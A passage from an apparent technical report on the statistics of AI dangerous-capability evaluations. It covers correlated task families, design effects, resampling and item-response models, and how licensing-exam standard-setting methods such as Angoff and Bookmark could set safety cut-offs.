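| D | 1 | −1.4 | 1.96 |
| E | 0 | −2.4 | 5.76 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 13.20 |

The clustered standard error is √13.2/20, or 18 percentage points. Treating all 20 tasks as independent would replace 13.2 with 4.8 and give a standard error of 11 points. The ratio of 13.2 to 4.8, called the design effect, is 2.75, so the battery provides as much information as about 7.3 independent tasks. Solving the variance formula for the correlation within families gives (2.75 − 1)/3, or 0.58.

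The estimate of 0.58 is very rough. Leaving out family E would have lowered it to 0.33, and leaving out family C would have raised it to 0.75. The standard error is uncertain too. With only five families, statisticians usually raise the variance by a factor of 5/4 and replace the multiplier of 1.96 with 2.78. The 95% interval for the pass rate then runs from 4% to beyond 100%.

Large benchmarks have enough clusters for the method to work properly. Miller applied it to Anthropic models on three such benchmarks. The last two columns are calculated from Miller's figures.

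| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Approximate design effect | Approximate effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 1,030 |
| MGSM (maths problems in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 710 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 2,900 |

DROP and RACE-H both have several questions about each passage, but DROP's effective sample size is nearly nine-tenths smaller than its number of questions, while RACE-H's is less than a fifth smaller. Part of the difference is that DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H only about three. Testers therefore can't assume that one standard correction works for all tasks that share a passage or an environment.

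Miller's formula assumes that the clusters are independent, so it cannot measure luck that affects the whole battery. Such luck raises every result and the average together, so the deviations from the average hardly change. If testers treated all 20 tasks as one family, the deviations would sum to zero and the formula would give a standard error of zero, even though the score is least trustworthy in this case.

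Testers also can't tell from one model's results whether it did well on families A and B because they suited this model or because they are easy for every model. Whether this matters depends on whether the threshold refers to these exact tasks or to a wider class of them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST's guidance on the subject, separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. If testers know what a dangerous model would score on these 20 tasks, an easy family causes no error, because they can set the cut-off higher. If the threshold is a success rate across a whole class of tasks, as it probably was in Anthropic's first policy, an unusually easy set of families can cause a false alarm and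 an unusually hard one can cause a miss.

### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

METR estimates uncertainty by resampling instead of using a formula. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated each model's time horizon from 170 tasks, with about eight runs per model on each. They then resampled the data at three levels, drawing at random with replacement: first task families, then tasks within each chosen family, then runs within each chosen task. They recalculated the result from the resampled data, repeated this 10,000 times, and used the spread of the results to measure the uncertainty.

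Resampling families works for almost any statistic, including a pass count. With the invented data above, drawing five families with replacement gives 3,125 equally likely combinations. About 26% of them have fewer than 10 passes, compared with a 12.8% chance for 20 independent tasks with a success rate of 0.6, and 97% have between 5 and 19 passes. Resampling tasks and attempts as well would usually widen the range.

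The procedure can only reuse families that are already in the battery. If every task runs in the same tool, the tasks in the artificial batteries all do too, so the spread across those batteries leaves out any variation due to the tool. The procedure also has very little to draw from when the battery has only three or four families.

Kwa and colleagues reduced the influence of large families by weighting each task by the inverse square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four families of one task each. In a plain pass count, it counts as much as 16 such families, so chance success on that one family can put a model over the cut-off.

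They also found that the errors in different models' time horizons were highly correlated, because a sample of unusually easy tasks raises the estimate for every model. They were therefore more confident in the trend from 2019 to 2025 (a doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240) than in the time horizon of any one model. A pass-count rule doesn't benefit from this correlation, because it compares a single model with a fixed number and so the error doesn't cancel out.

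### Small batteries and Bayesian models

Testers usually turn a standard error into a 95% interval by taking 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the approximation is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions.

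They tested this on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 success rates and, for each one, generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 independent questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

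The approximation fails for a model that passes no tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0 out of 13 on simulated attacks, so its ordinary and clustered standard errors are both zero, and the interval for its success rate runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 23% if the tasks are independent, and correlation would widen it.

For clustered questions, Miller's correction was not enough in small samples, and only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size. This method starts with a prior distribution over the overall success rate and the strength of the clustering, then gives more weight to combinations of the two that make the observed results more likely. The simulation favoured it because the data came from the distributions it assumed. But when Bowyer and colleagues simulated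 data from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones.

A Bayesian model can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate, but it can't add information to the data. The table uses the beta-binomial model for the five invented families, with the average success rate fixed at 0.6. For each correlation, it shows the likelihood of the results relative to their likelihood at the best-fitting correlation.

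| Correlation within families | Relative likelihood of the results |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 |
| 1/6 | 0.26 |
| 1/3 | 0.66 |
| 0.57 (best fit) | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 |

The results are fairly strong evidence against independence, but a conventional 95% range for the correlation runs from about 0.1 to beyond 0.9. With so little data, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues chose one that assumes an average correlation of about 0.6 before any results are seen, which is cautious for a battery.

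Larger hierarchical models analyse many AI models together and estimate the terms for capability, family and task at once. They help most when each AI model has few results, because the estimate for one family can draw on data from the others. Keller and colleagues recommend a class called generalized linear mixed models. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the guidance, the agency fitted them to results from 22 AI models on three question benchmarks. The mixed models gave much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages did, with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions about the data.

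These statistical models can also be used to identify where the variation comes from, as medical examiners do with clinical exam scores. The tested AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On questions about reading small tables, they were consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about the validity of arguments, they varied more from one attempt to the next. Testers would gain more from adding new tasks to a battery like the first, and from running extra attempts on one like the second.

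On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty question writers assigned and how hard the questions were for AI models. Testers who label tasks as easy or hard by judgement may therefore misjudge the shared difficulty of a task family. All three benchmarks in the guidance consist of questions, so the results don't establish how correlated agent tasks are.

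### Item response theory and Q3

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates each respondent's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of results. Its simplest form is the equation at the start of this section without $U_j$ and $V_{jf}$. More complex versions allow for lucky guesses, or for differences in how sharply questions separate strong respondents from weak ones.

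The psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed a statistic called Q3 in 1984 to check for correlation that ability does not explain. The analyst fits the model and calculates each respondent's chance of passing each question. Subtracting that chance from the actual result leaves a residual, which is positive for a surprising pass and negative for a surprising failure. Q3 for two questions is the correlation between their residuals across respondents. If AI models that do better or worse than predicted on one task tend to do the same on another, the two tasks share something besides the ability.

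*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* calculated Q3 for five standard benchmarks, using between 3,467 and 4,680 models from a public leaderboard for each. With that many models, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above 0.05. The average Q3 ranged from 0.002 to 0.011. After a standard adjustment, Q3 was above 0.20 for 0.2% of question pairs in GSM8K, about 1% in HellaSwag and ARC, and 2.1% in TruthfulQA.

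The low averages are weak evidence that the tasks are nearly independent. In the simplest version of the theory, the fit sets each model's ability so that its predicted number of passes equals its actual number. Each model's residuals then add up to zero, which pushes the average Q3 over all pairs of *n* questions close to −1/(*n* − 1), regardless of what the questions have in common. That is about −0.05 for a 20-task battery and practically zero for thousands of questions. The adaptive-testing study used a more elaborate version, in which this holds only approximately, but the average is still a poor guide. The earlier figure of 18.6 independent tasks for a 20-task battery was calculated by using HellaSwag's average Q3 as the correlation between tasks. A battery whose tasks all depended on one tool could have the same average and be worth far fewer independent tasks.

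Q3 doesn't detect the tool's effect, for the same reason that one model's results don't. The fitted "ability" is $C_j+U_j$, so it includes skill with the tool, which therefore doesn't appear in the residuals. High Q3 values for individual pairs of tasks are still useful because they can help testers find pairs that share a trick or template.

Some of the models are also closely related, so the effective sample is smaller than the thousands of respondents suggest. On ARC, 321 of the roughly 3,600 models belonged to the Mixtral family alone. The results can also go out of date. When the study estimated ARC's question parameters from models released before May 2024 and applied them to later ones, the error in estimated ability rose from 0.084–0.117 to 0.126–0.162. A cut-off for dangerous capabilities concerns models stronger than any in the data, so testers would have to extrapolate even further.

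### Testlet models

Exam writers call a group of questions about one passage or case a testlet. A testlet model keeps the family term $V_{jf}$ and estimates how much it varies between respondents. Each respondent has a general ability plus an upward or downward adjustment for each family, and the variance of those adjustments measures the correlation within the family. If the variance is 1 on the log-odds scale, passes within a family correlate at about 0.17 for an AI model with even odds of passing each task, which is close to the 1/6 in the earlier examples.

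This is the most direct way to estimate family luck, because $D_i$ accounts for shared difficulty separately. If every model finds a family easy, its tasks have low difficulties and the family needs no bonus. The bonus measures only how much better some models do on the family than their overall ability predicts.

The method needs enough models to estimate that variance and enough families to estimate each model's general ability. Ten models and five families would give only 50 bonuses, one for each model in each family, and each would be estimated from a handful of passes and failures. Testers must also sort the tasks into families correctly. If two families rely on the same software library and the testers don't know it, the method treats the families as independent and underestimates the correlation. Luck that affects the whole battery is again counted as part of a model's general ability.

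### Why two measurements seem to disagree

The low Q3 values appear to conflict with *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, which found that counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The study ran two small models 25 times on each of four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a security-testing tool. It converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and grouped prompts whose embeddings were close.

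Part of the conflict disappears because a small share of correlated pairs can cause a large loss of information. If a benchmark had 5,600 questions, as in the HellaSwag analysis, and they formed 100 families of 56, fewer than 1% of all pairs would be within a family. If those pairs correlated at 0.20 and the rest not at all, the average correlation would be only 0.002. Yet the design effect would be 1 + 55 × 0.20, or 12, so the 5,600 questions would give only as much information as about 470 independent ones. HellaSwag's correlated pairs may not form families like these, but the percentage of correlated pairs alone can't rule out a similar loss.

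The two studies also measure different things. Q3 removes the difficulty of each question, so two near-identical questions that are equally hard for every model need not have a high Q3. The embedding study would count them as one sample. It also assumes that all prompts in a group have exactly the same success rate, which makes every prompt after the first redundant. Garak's prompts often repeat a template around a known weakness, so they probably contain more duplication than general questions do.

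Three benchmarks appear in both studies, and the two measures rank them in different orders. The embedding study measured how strongly each benchmark's texts cluster, on a scale where 0.5 means random scatter and 1 means strong clustering.

| Benchmark | Clustering of the texts | Average Q3 | Pairs with adjusted Q3 above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.723 | 0.004 | 1.0% |
| GSM8K | 0.707 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
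| TruthfulQA | 0.674 | 0.011 | 2.1% |

TruthfulQA has the least clustered texts of the three and the most pairs with a high Q3. Three benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, but a questionnaire for people gives similar evidence. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (Huang, Zhang and Chang, 2026) compared how similar 36 questions about close relationships were with the correlations left in 35,278 people's answers after fitting an item response model. Two measures of shared wording barely tracked those correlations (0.06 and −0.10). An AI model's ratings of similarity tracked them much better (0.50).

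However, the questionnaire covers both anxiety and avoidance, and Huang and colleagues seem to have fitted a single trait, so some of the 0.50 may come from the AI model distinguishing anxiety questions from avoidance questions. Their word-based measures are also cruder than the embeddings in the Garak study. Still, testers who sort a battery into families by the wording of the instructions could easily get the families wrong.

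For one model on one set of attacks, the embedding study's correction narrowed the 95% interval for the success rate from 22%–40% to 24%–28%. The corrected figure averages over the groups of prompts in the benchmark and doesn't allow for the different groups another benchmark might have contained. In NIST's terms, it is closer to benchmark accuracy, so it is of limited use for a threshold that covers a wider class of tasks.

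### Long agent tasks

Neither study provides much evidence about batteries of agent tasks. A model can fail an agent task because of the practice network, the tools or a time limit, none of which need appear in the wording of the instructions. The leaderboard data cover thousands of models because short questions take little compute to run, but few models ever attempt a long hacking challenge.

The closest thing to a direct estimate of the correlation comes from METR's software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks in 79 families. When a model attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. About 60% would be expected if every attempt were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and on how long the task takes a person.

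Much of that gap may arise simply because some tasks are harder for AI than their length suggests, and a model will fail such a task every time. This fits *When More Sampling Hurts*, where difficulty explained nearly all the agreement between attempts. Nguyen and Fithian therefore gave each task its own difficulty, which depends on its length, its family and factors specific to that task. They also added a correlation between attempts to account for whatever the task's difficulty and the model's ability don't capture.

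Nguyen and Fithian's family term is a shared difficulty, which makes a family harder or easier for all 26 models alike. It matters for a threshold that covers a wider class of tasks, since a new battery might contain harder families. But it does not capture whether a particular model happens to do well or badly in a particular family, and they do not report its size as a single number. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. That figure cannot be used instead, because it compares models across tasks, and much of it reflects that short tasks are easier than long ones.

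METR's data could probably support a better estimate. Adding a testlet term to Nguyen and Fithian's analysis would give up to 2,054 combinations of model and task family, although many would add little information because the model passes or fails every task in the family. The families average about three tasks each, so if they were all the same size and the correlation within them were 1/6, the design effect would be about 1.3. A hacking battery with four families of five tasks would have a design effect of 1.7 at the same correlation, and far fewer families from which to estimate the correlation.

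To measure luck across a whole battery, testers would need to change what the tasks have in common. They could run the same tasks with a second set of tools, or give the same models another battery built by a different team for the same capability. If some models do better on one version and others do better on the other, and the differences are larger than chance and ordinary variation between tasks would explain, their size shows roughly how large $U_j$ is. Testing even a few models would reveal a large effect, such as a tool that one of them cannot operate. Without that comparison, a developer has to choose a range of plausible correlations and check that its cut-off gives acceptable error rates throughout the range.

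## How licensing exams turn expert judgement into a cut-off

A developer that knew exactly how correlated its tasks were would still have to choose a cut-off. Examining boards make the same choice when they license doctors or pilots, and they call it standard setting. Cizek, in *Setting Passing Scores*, mentions a 1980s catalogue of 38 methods. All of them depend on experts' judgement, because there is nothing else to consult. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, write that even perfectly trained judges using a perfect method would have no "true" cut score to find.

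### Whether every cut-off is arbitrary

Early standard setters often treated the passing score as an unknown quantity that a panel could estimate, much as a pollster estimates support for a party. In 1978, as Cizek recounts, the educational statistician Gene Glass argued that every standard was "either blatantly arbitrary" or derived from arbitrary premises, and called the decisions behind them "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". The charge is hard to dismiss, since ability usually rises smoothly and a candidate who scores 69 hardly differs from one who scores 70.

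James Block and James Popham replied that standard setting was not arbitrary, at least in the sense of capricious, because a panel can use its discretion carefully and give reasons. The debate soon ended without a winner. Boards kept setting standards, but fewer specialists still claimed to be estimating a real quantity.

Cizek's own answer borrows from the legal idea of due process. It treats standard setting as "the proper following of a prescribed, rational system of rules" that ends in a number. A board can defend its passing score by showing that it chose qualified judges, trained them, fixed the method beforehand and recorded what they did. Zieky and Perie advise boards to keep records that would let someone later reconstruct and defend every step. They also want judges who have no personal reason to be strict or lenient, which would rule out many of a developer's staff.

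A cut-off set through due process is accountable but not necessarily accurate. Two panels could both follow the rules and arrive at different numbers, and even a careful panel could set a cut-off that would miss most dangerous models.

Cizek borrows a distinction from Michael Kane, a specialist in test validity, between the performance standard and the passing score. The performance standard is the level of ability that is good enough for some purpose, and the passing score is the point on the test that represents it. Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, describes the first as policymaking and the second as putting the policy into operation. For an AI developer, the arbitrary part is deciding how much danger to tolerate, which is a value judgement, and Glass was right that no statistics will settle it. What a model at that level of danger would score on a given battery is a factual question,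 even if nobody can yet answer it well.

AI developers already work in these two stages. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that testers can't observe whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but can observe whether the model helps that person pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. The developer then picks a pass condition on such proxy tasks that suggests the model is still some margin short of the real threshold. Anterola and colleagues try to make the value judgement more explicit by deriving thresholds for cyber and biological misuse from expected harm.

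### The borderline model

In most methods for setting an exam's cut-off, judges imagine a person who only just deserves to pass. Leo Nedelsky, who proposed one of the first methods in 1954, called this person the "F-D student", after the grades on either side of the cut-off. Zieky and Perie warn judges not to think about the average passing candidate, who is well above the cut-off and so doesn't help to locate it.

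For dangerous capabilities, the counterpart is the borderline model, a hypothetical model that only just has the capability. Gekker and colleagues say that at least an expert should be able to recognise the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. For lateral movement, they set that level at a high probability of going undetected by standard security software. This is a start, but raters would need more detail, including what "high" means, which tools the model has, how much computation it can use and how many attempts it gets.

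### Angoff's method

The best-known method takes its name from William Angoff, who described it in 1971 and credited it to a colleague, Ledyard Tucker. Each expert goes through the test and estimates, for every question, the probability that a borderline candidate would get it right. Experts who find probabilities awkward can imagine 100 borderline candidates and say how many would succeed. The sum of one expert's estimates is that expert's cut-off, and the panel's cut-off is usually the average. With *J* raters, and $p_{ij}$ as rater *j*'s estimate for task *i*, it is

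$$\hat k=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{ij}$$

For a dangerous-capability battery, the method needs only the tasks, a description of the borderline model and some experts, so it can be used before any dangerous model exists. The invented example below has three raters and uses six harmless office tasks as placeholders.

| Task | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
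| Rename 200 files by a rule | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Find an error in a spreadsheet | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Set up a simple website | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Repair a failing program | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Merge two customer databases | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Timetable a large conference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Sum | 3.6 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

The three cut-offs have a standard deviation of 0.6. Dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 0.35 tasks, which measures how much the average would typically vary from one panel of three to another. With only three judges, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, from 2.1 to 5.1, so the panel has ruled out very little on a six-task battery. Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15 judges.

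This standard error measures only disagreement between raters. If all three had the same mistaken picture of the borderline model, they would agree closely and the standard error would be small. Boards often let raters compare their estimates and revise them over two or three rounds, which also reduces the standard error by bringing the estimates closer together. Ricker reports an objection that the usual formula stops applying after the first round because the raters are no longer independent.

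A cut-off of 3.6 also has to be rounded to a whole number. Cizek advises boards to round up, so that nobody passes with less than the recommended score. Rounding up protects the public in an exam, but it makes a dangerous-capability test less likely to flag a model. If the average ratings are right and the tasks are independent, the borderline model goes unflagged 45% of the time with a cut-off of 4 and 15% of the time with a cut-off of 3.

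Angoff first suggested a simpler method, in which the expert just says whether a borderline candidate would get each question right, and the number of yeses is the cut-off. Ricker describes one comparison in which this gave almost the same result as using probabilities and another in which it was less stable. On a battery of similar tasks, it could set the cut-off far too high or far too low. If the borderline model has a 0.6 chance at each of 20 tasks, an expert will correctly think it more likely than not to pass each one, and the cut-off will be 20. The borderline model would reach that about once in 27,000 tries if the tasks were independent. At a 0.4 chance, the cut-off would be zero and the rule would flag every model.

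### Why the Angoff sum cannot be the safety cut-off

A model's expected number of passes is the sum of its chances on the separate tasks:

$$E(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

This holds whether or not the tasks are correlated, so Angoff raters can ignore correlation, which is hard to estimate. For the same reason, the sum doesn't show how far scores spread around the average, and a miss rate depends on that spread.

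Suppose the dangerous model in the 20-task example, with its success rate of 0.6, is the borderline model. Raters who judged every task perfectly would set the cut-off at 12.

| | Independent tasks | Correlation of 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff sum | 12 | 12 |
| Borderline models missed at a cut-off of 12 | 40.4% | 43.7% |
| Cut-off that misses about 13% of them | 10 | 7 |

The rule misses slightly under half of borderline models because a score of exactly 12 counts as a flag. Zieky and Perie likewise note that if a board sets an exam's passing score at the borderline candidate's expected score, that candidate has about a 50% chance of passing. A licensing board may be able to accept this, because the borderline candidates who pass are just competent enough to practise. But borderline models in a dangerous-capability test are just dangerous enough to need protections, and nearly half of them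 would be released without any under this rule.

"About half" assumes that scores are spread fairly evenly around the average, and lopsided scores can change the figure considerably. The two unusual batteries described earlier both have an average success rate of 0.6 and a correlation of 1/6. At a cut-off of 12, the rule misses 27% of dangerous models in the battery where one in ten cannot operate a tool that every task requires. It misses 60% in the battery where one in five has found a shortcut that solves every task, because those models pull up the average and most of the others score below it.

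The Angoff sum is still a useful estimate of the centre of the borderline model's scores. A developer would have to set the cut-off some distance below the sum, depending on how widely the scores spread and how serious each kind of error would be.

### The Bookmark method

In the Bookmark method, which dates from the 1990s, experts get the questions in order of difficulty, easiest first. Each expert asks whether a borderline candidate would probably answer each question correctly, and places a bookmark at the first question where the answer is no. The method's inventors defined "probably" as a chance of at least 0.67. A statistician then uses item response theory to find the ability at which a candidate has a 0.67 chance on the last question before the bookmark, and converts that ability into a score.

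Suppose six tasks have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the log-odds scale, and an expert thinks the borderline model would probably manage the first three. If "probably" means a two-thirds chance at the third task, the model has an ability of log 2, or 0.69, and its chances on all six tasks add up to an expected score of 3.2. The same bookmark would give 2.5 if "probably" meant a chance of 0.5, and 3.8 if it meant 0.8. The choice of probability therefore affects the cut-off about as much as the choice of rater did in the Angoff example.

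Experts may find the Bookmark method easier because they don't have to put a number on every question. But testers must first know how difficult the tasks are, which takes results from many AI models. They could instead use the time a skilled person needs as a measure of difficulty, but this might put the tasks in the wrong order for AI. *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting* (Wyse, 2009) shows that gaps in difficulty between questions can also bias the result, because an expert whose intended standard falls inside a gap can't place the bookmark there. These gaps will usually be wider in a 20-task battery than in a school test with a hundred questions.

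### Methods based on judged performances

Zieky and Perie prefer the contrasting-groups method, in which experts sort real test takers into qualified and unqualified without knowing their scores. The board calculates the proportion of qualified people at each score, smooths the curve, and usually puts the cut-off where the proportion reaches 50%. This is the only method in their primer that lets a board estimate how often it would pass unqualified people and how often it would fail qualified ones. Zieky and Perie suggest at least 100 people in each group.

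The AI version would need models known to be dangerous and models known to be safe, and few are known to be dangerous. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, but it based the first rating partly on test results, so using that rating to set a cut-off on similar tests would be circular. Two successive models from one company would also be weak evidence about other developers' models.

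The borderline-group method needs even rarer examples. Experts pick out actual candidates who are on the line, and the board sets the cut-off at the group's median score, so about half of the group scores at or below it. A more elaborate version, borderline regression, is common in practical medical exams, where an examiner watches each candidate perform, fills in a checklist and separately gives an overall grade, such as fail, borderline, pass or good. The board draws a best-fitting line through all the candidates' grades and checklist scores, and uses the checklist score that corresponds to "borderline" as the cut-off.

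Borderline regression fits a straight line to every candidate's results, so it can work with few borderline candidates, or in principle none. AI testers could try it if experts watched a range of models attempt realistic work and graded how dangerous each one was without seeing its score on the battery. Most models would probably get low grades, however, so the line would have to extend beyond the data to reach the borderline grade. It would also be fitted to perhaps a dozen points, several of them from related models.

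Human experts could take the place of dangerous models when setting a cut-off. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical AI, based its cut-off on physicians' scores. Physicians wrote responses to 285 cases, and a separate group of physicians scored them against a checklist for each case. The average response met about 10 of the criteria on its checklist, so 10 became the cut-off. The paper cites contrasting-groups and borderline-group methods as precedents, though an average across physicians is neither. If the scores were roughly symmetrical, about half of the physicians' responses would fall below the cut-off. *ClinConsensus* presents the number as a reference point and says it is "not a universal clinical safety threshold".

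For a battery of hacking tasks, testers could recruit security professionals who have broken into well-defended networks with permission, along with programmers who could not do this. Both groups would be much easier to find than dangerous models. But an AI model as dangerous as a professional might get a very different score, because it can be better than any person at some steps and worse than a beginner at others. It can also make thousands of attempts, so it might be dangerous even if it succeeds less often than a person.

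### Hofstee's compromise

Willem Hofstee, a Dutch psychologist, designed a method for boards that worry about failing too many people. Each judge gives the lowest and highest passing scores they would accept, and the lowest and highest failure rates. On a graph with the passing score along the bottom and the failure rate up the side, these numbers form a rectangle. The board draws a diagonal from the corner with the lowest score and highest failure rate to the corner with the highest score and lowest failure rate. It then plots the failure rate that each passing score would produce, and sets the passing score where the two lines cross.

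To use Hofstee's method, a developer would need scores from a representative set of models and would have to decide what share of them it could accept flagging. Collecting the scores is feasible, but setting an acceptable share is a bad idea for a safety rule. An exam board can assume that this year's candidates are about as good as last year's, but AI models improve so quickly that every model in the next generation might be dangerous. A limit on the share of flags would then raise the cut-off when it should stay the same. The method could still show that a proposed cut-off would flag every model on the market, in which case the developer would have reason to check either the cut-off or the models.

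### How well experts estimate difficulty

Angoff's method is the most practical of these for AI, so it matters whether experts can make the estimates it requires. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, tested this by asking 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their 724 students would do on a 50-question science test. The teachers were not very accurate about their students as a whole, and they were worse about the borderline group. Unlike these teachers, who knew their students, AI experts would be estimating the performance of a model they had never seen.

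A 1993 study of American national tests found inconsistent judgements, especially of easy and hard questions, and concluded that the method was fundamentally flawed, according to a summary of the evidence from IGI Global, an academic publisher. Another study in the summary found that teachers could tell which questions were harder than others, but not how hard each one was.

An expert can misjudge individual tasks and still get a good sum, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* (Bramley, 2020) simulated how much error remains. The simulation assumed a correlation of 0.6 between judged and actual difficulty, which is typical of published Angoff studies. On a 60-mark test, the cut-off was within one mark of the correct one about half the time, and at least three marks out about a quarter of the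 time. These figures are probably optimistic, because the simulation also assumed that judges get the average difficulty right.

Averaging more raters' estimates doesn't remove an error they all share. If every rater overestimates the borderline model's chances by 0.1 on each of 20 tasks, the cut-off is two tasks too high. Bramley mentions evidence that judges think easy questions are harder than they are and hard questions easier. Developers tend to fill dangerous-capability batteries with hard tasks to avoid saturation, so this bias would push the cut-off up and increase misses. Suppose the borderline model's true chance is 0.2 at each of 20 independent tasks, but raters put it at 0.35. They would set the cut-off at 7 instead of 4, and the rule would miss the borderline model 91% of the time instead of 41%.

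Trying the tasks on a few candidates may work better than asking experts how difficult they are. Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, analysed six school mathematics exam papers whose questions experts had compared for difficulty. The strength of the correlation between the experts' combined judgement and actual difficulty ranged from 0.26 to 0.57, which made it about as informative as one pupil's results. Results from five pupils were almost certain to be more informative than the experts' judgement.

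Zieky and Perie recommend giving Angoff judges real test results to check their estimates against. For an AI panel, these could come from about five existing models. The results would show when a task is broken or trivially easy, which experts might not notice from reading the instructions. They are less helpful for hard tasks that none of the models can do, and the borderline model's score often depends on those tasks.

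AI models can also serve as raters. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, September 2026) compared the cut-offs that ten medical teachers and five language models set for a 120-question exam. The teachers' average cut-off was 69.1% and the models' was 68.9%. After the researchers lowered both by one standard error of measurement, to allow for chance in students' scores, the same 52 of 73 students passed under each.

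The averages agreed closely, but individual teachers' cut-offs ranged from 59% to 81%, or from about 12 to 16 passes on a 20-task battery. If AI experts varied as much, the average cut-off from a panel of three would have a standard error of about 0.9 tasks on that battery, and from a panel of ten about 0.5.

The language models were more consistent, with cut-offs between 66% and 72%. Their estimates also correlated better with the questions' actual difficulty (0.55, compared with 0.44 for the teachers), though Kassab and colleagues did not test whether that difference was statistically significant. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since AI judges often make the same mistakes. One language model defined the borderline student by grades, another by typical errors, and a third gave hardly any description. Their cut-offs may have been similar because their training data included medical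 exams and the usual pass marks. No comparable record exists of what a borderline-dangerous AI model can do.

### Borderline models with uneven strengths

The teachers in these studies had at least met borderline students, who tend to be shaky on most of a subject and worse on the hard parts. AI models' strengths and weaknesses are less predictable. One model might write excellent exploits but get detected on the network, while another is stealthy but needs a published exploit to get in. The two could be equally dangerous overall, but an expert's estimates will depend on which one they picture.

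The average of these estimates describes a borderline model unlike either kind the raters pictured. Suppose a battery has 15 tasks on writing exploits and 5 on stealth. The first kind of borderline model passes each exploit task with probability 0.9 and each stealth task with probability 0.3, and the second kind has these probabilities reversed. Their expected scores are 15 and 9, so if half the raters picture each kind, the Angoff cut-off is 12. If the tasks are independent, the rule then misses the first kind less than 2% of the time and the second kind about 90% of the time. The average miss rate across the two kinds is 46%, which looks like the usual "about half" but hides how often the rule misses the second kind.

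Training raters to share one picture of the borderline model, as exam boards recommend, would reduce their disagreement but not solve the problem. If they all pictured the exploit writer, the cut-off would rise to 15, which the stealthy model would almost never reach. A panel could instead describe several borderline profiles, rate the tasks separately for each, and report all the sums. The profile with the lowest sum would be the kind of dangerous model the battery is worst at catching. A large gap between the sums would be a reason to rebalance the tasks or to set a separate requirement for each skill, as some clinical exams do with their stations.

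### From benchmark tasks to real-world harm

All of this assumes that someone has already decided which model is borderline, and expert elicitation can help with that decision. In Angoff's method, raters start from a level of danger and estimate success on tasks. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has asked experts to start from success on tasks and estimate the level of danger.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses five challenges from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges that lists the fastest human team's time for each. Those times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours for the five chosen. The study describes a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success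 without AI at 25%. For each challenge, security experts then estimated the group's chance of success if it had an AI model that could solve that challenge but nothing harder.

The experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest challenges would raise it to 40–65%. In principle, a developer could turn these estimates into a threshold by choosing the highest chance it would tolerate and finding the corresponding challenge.

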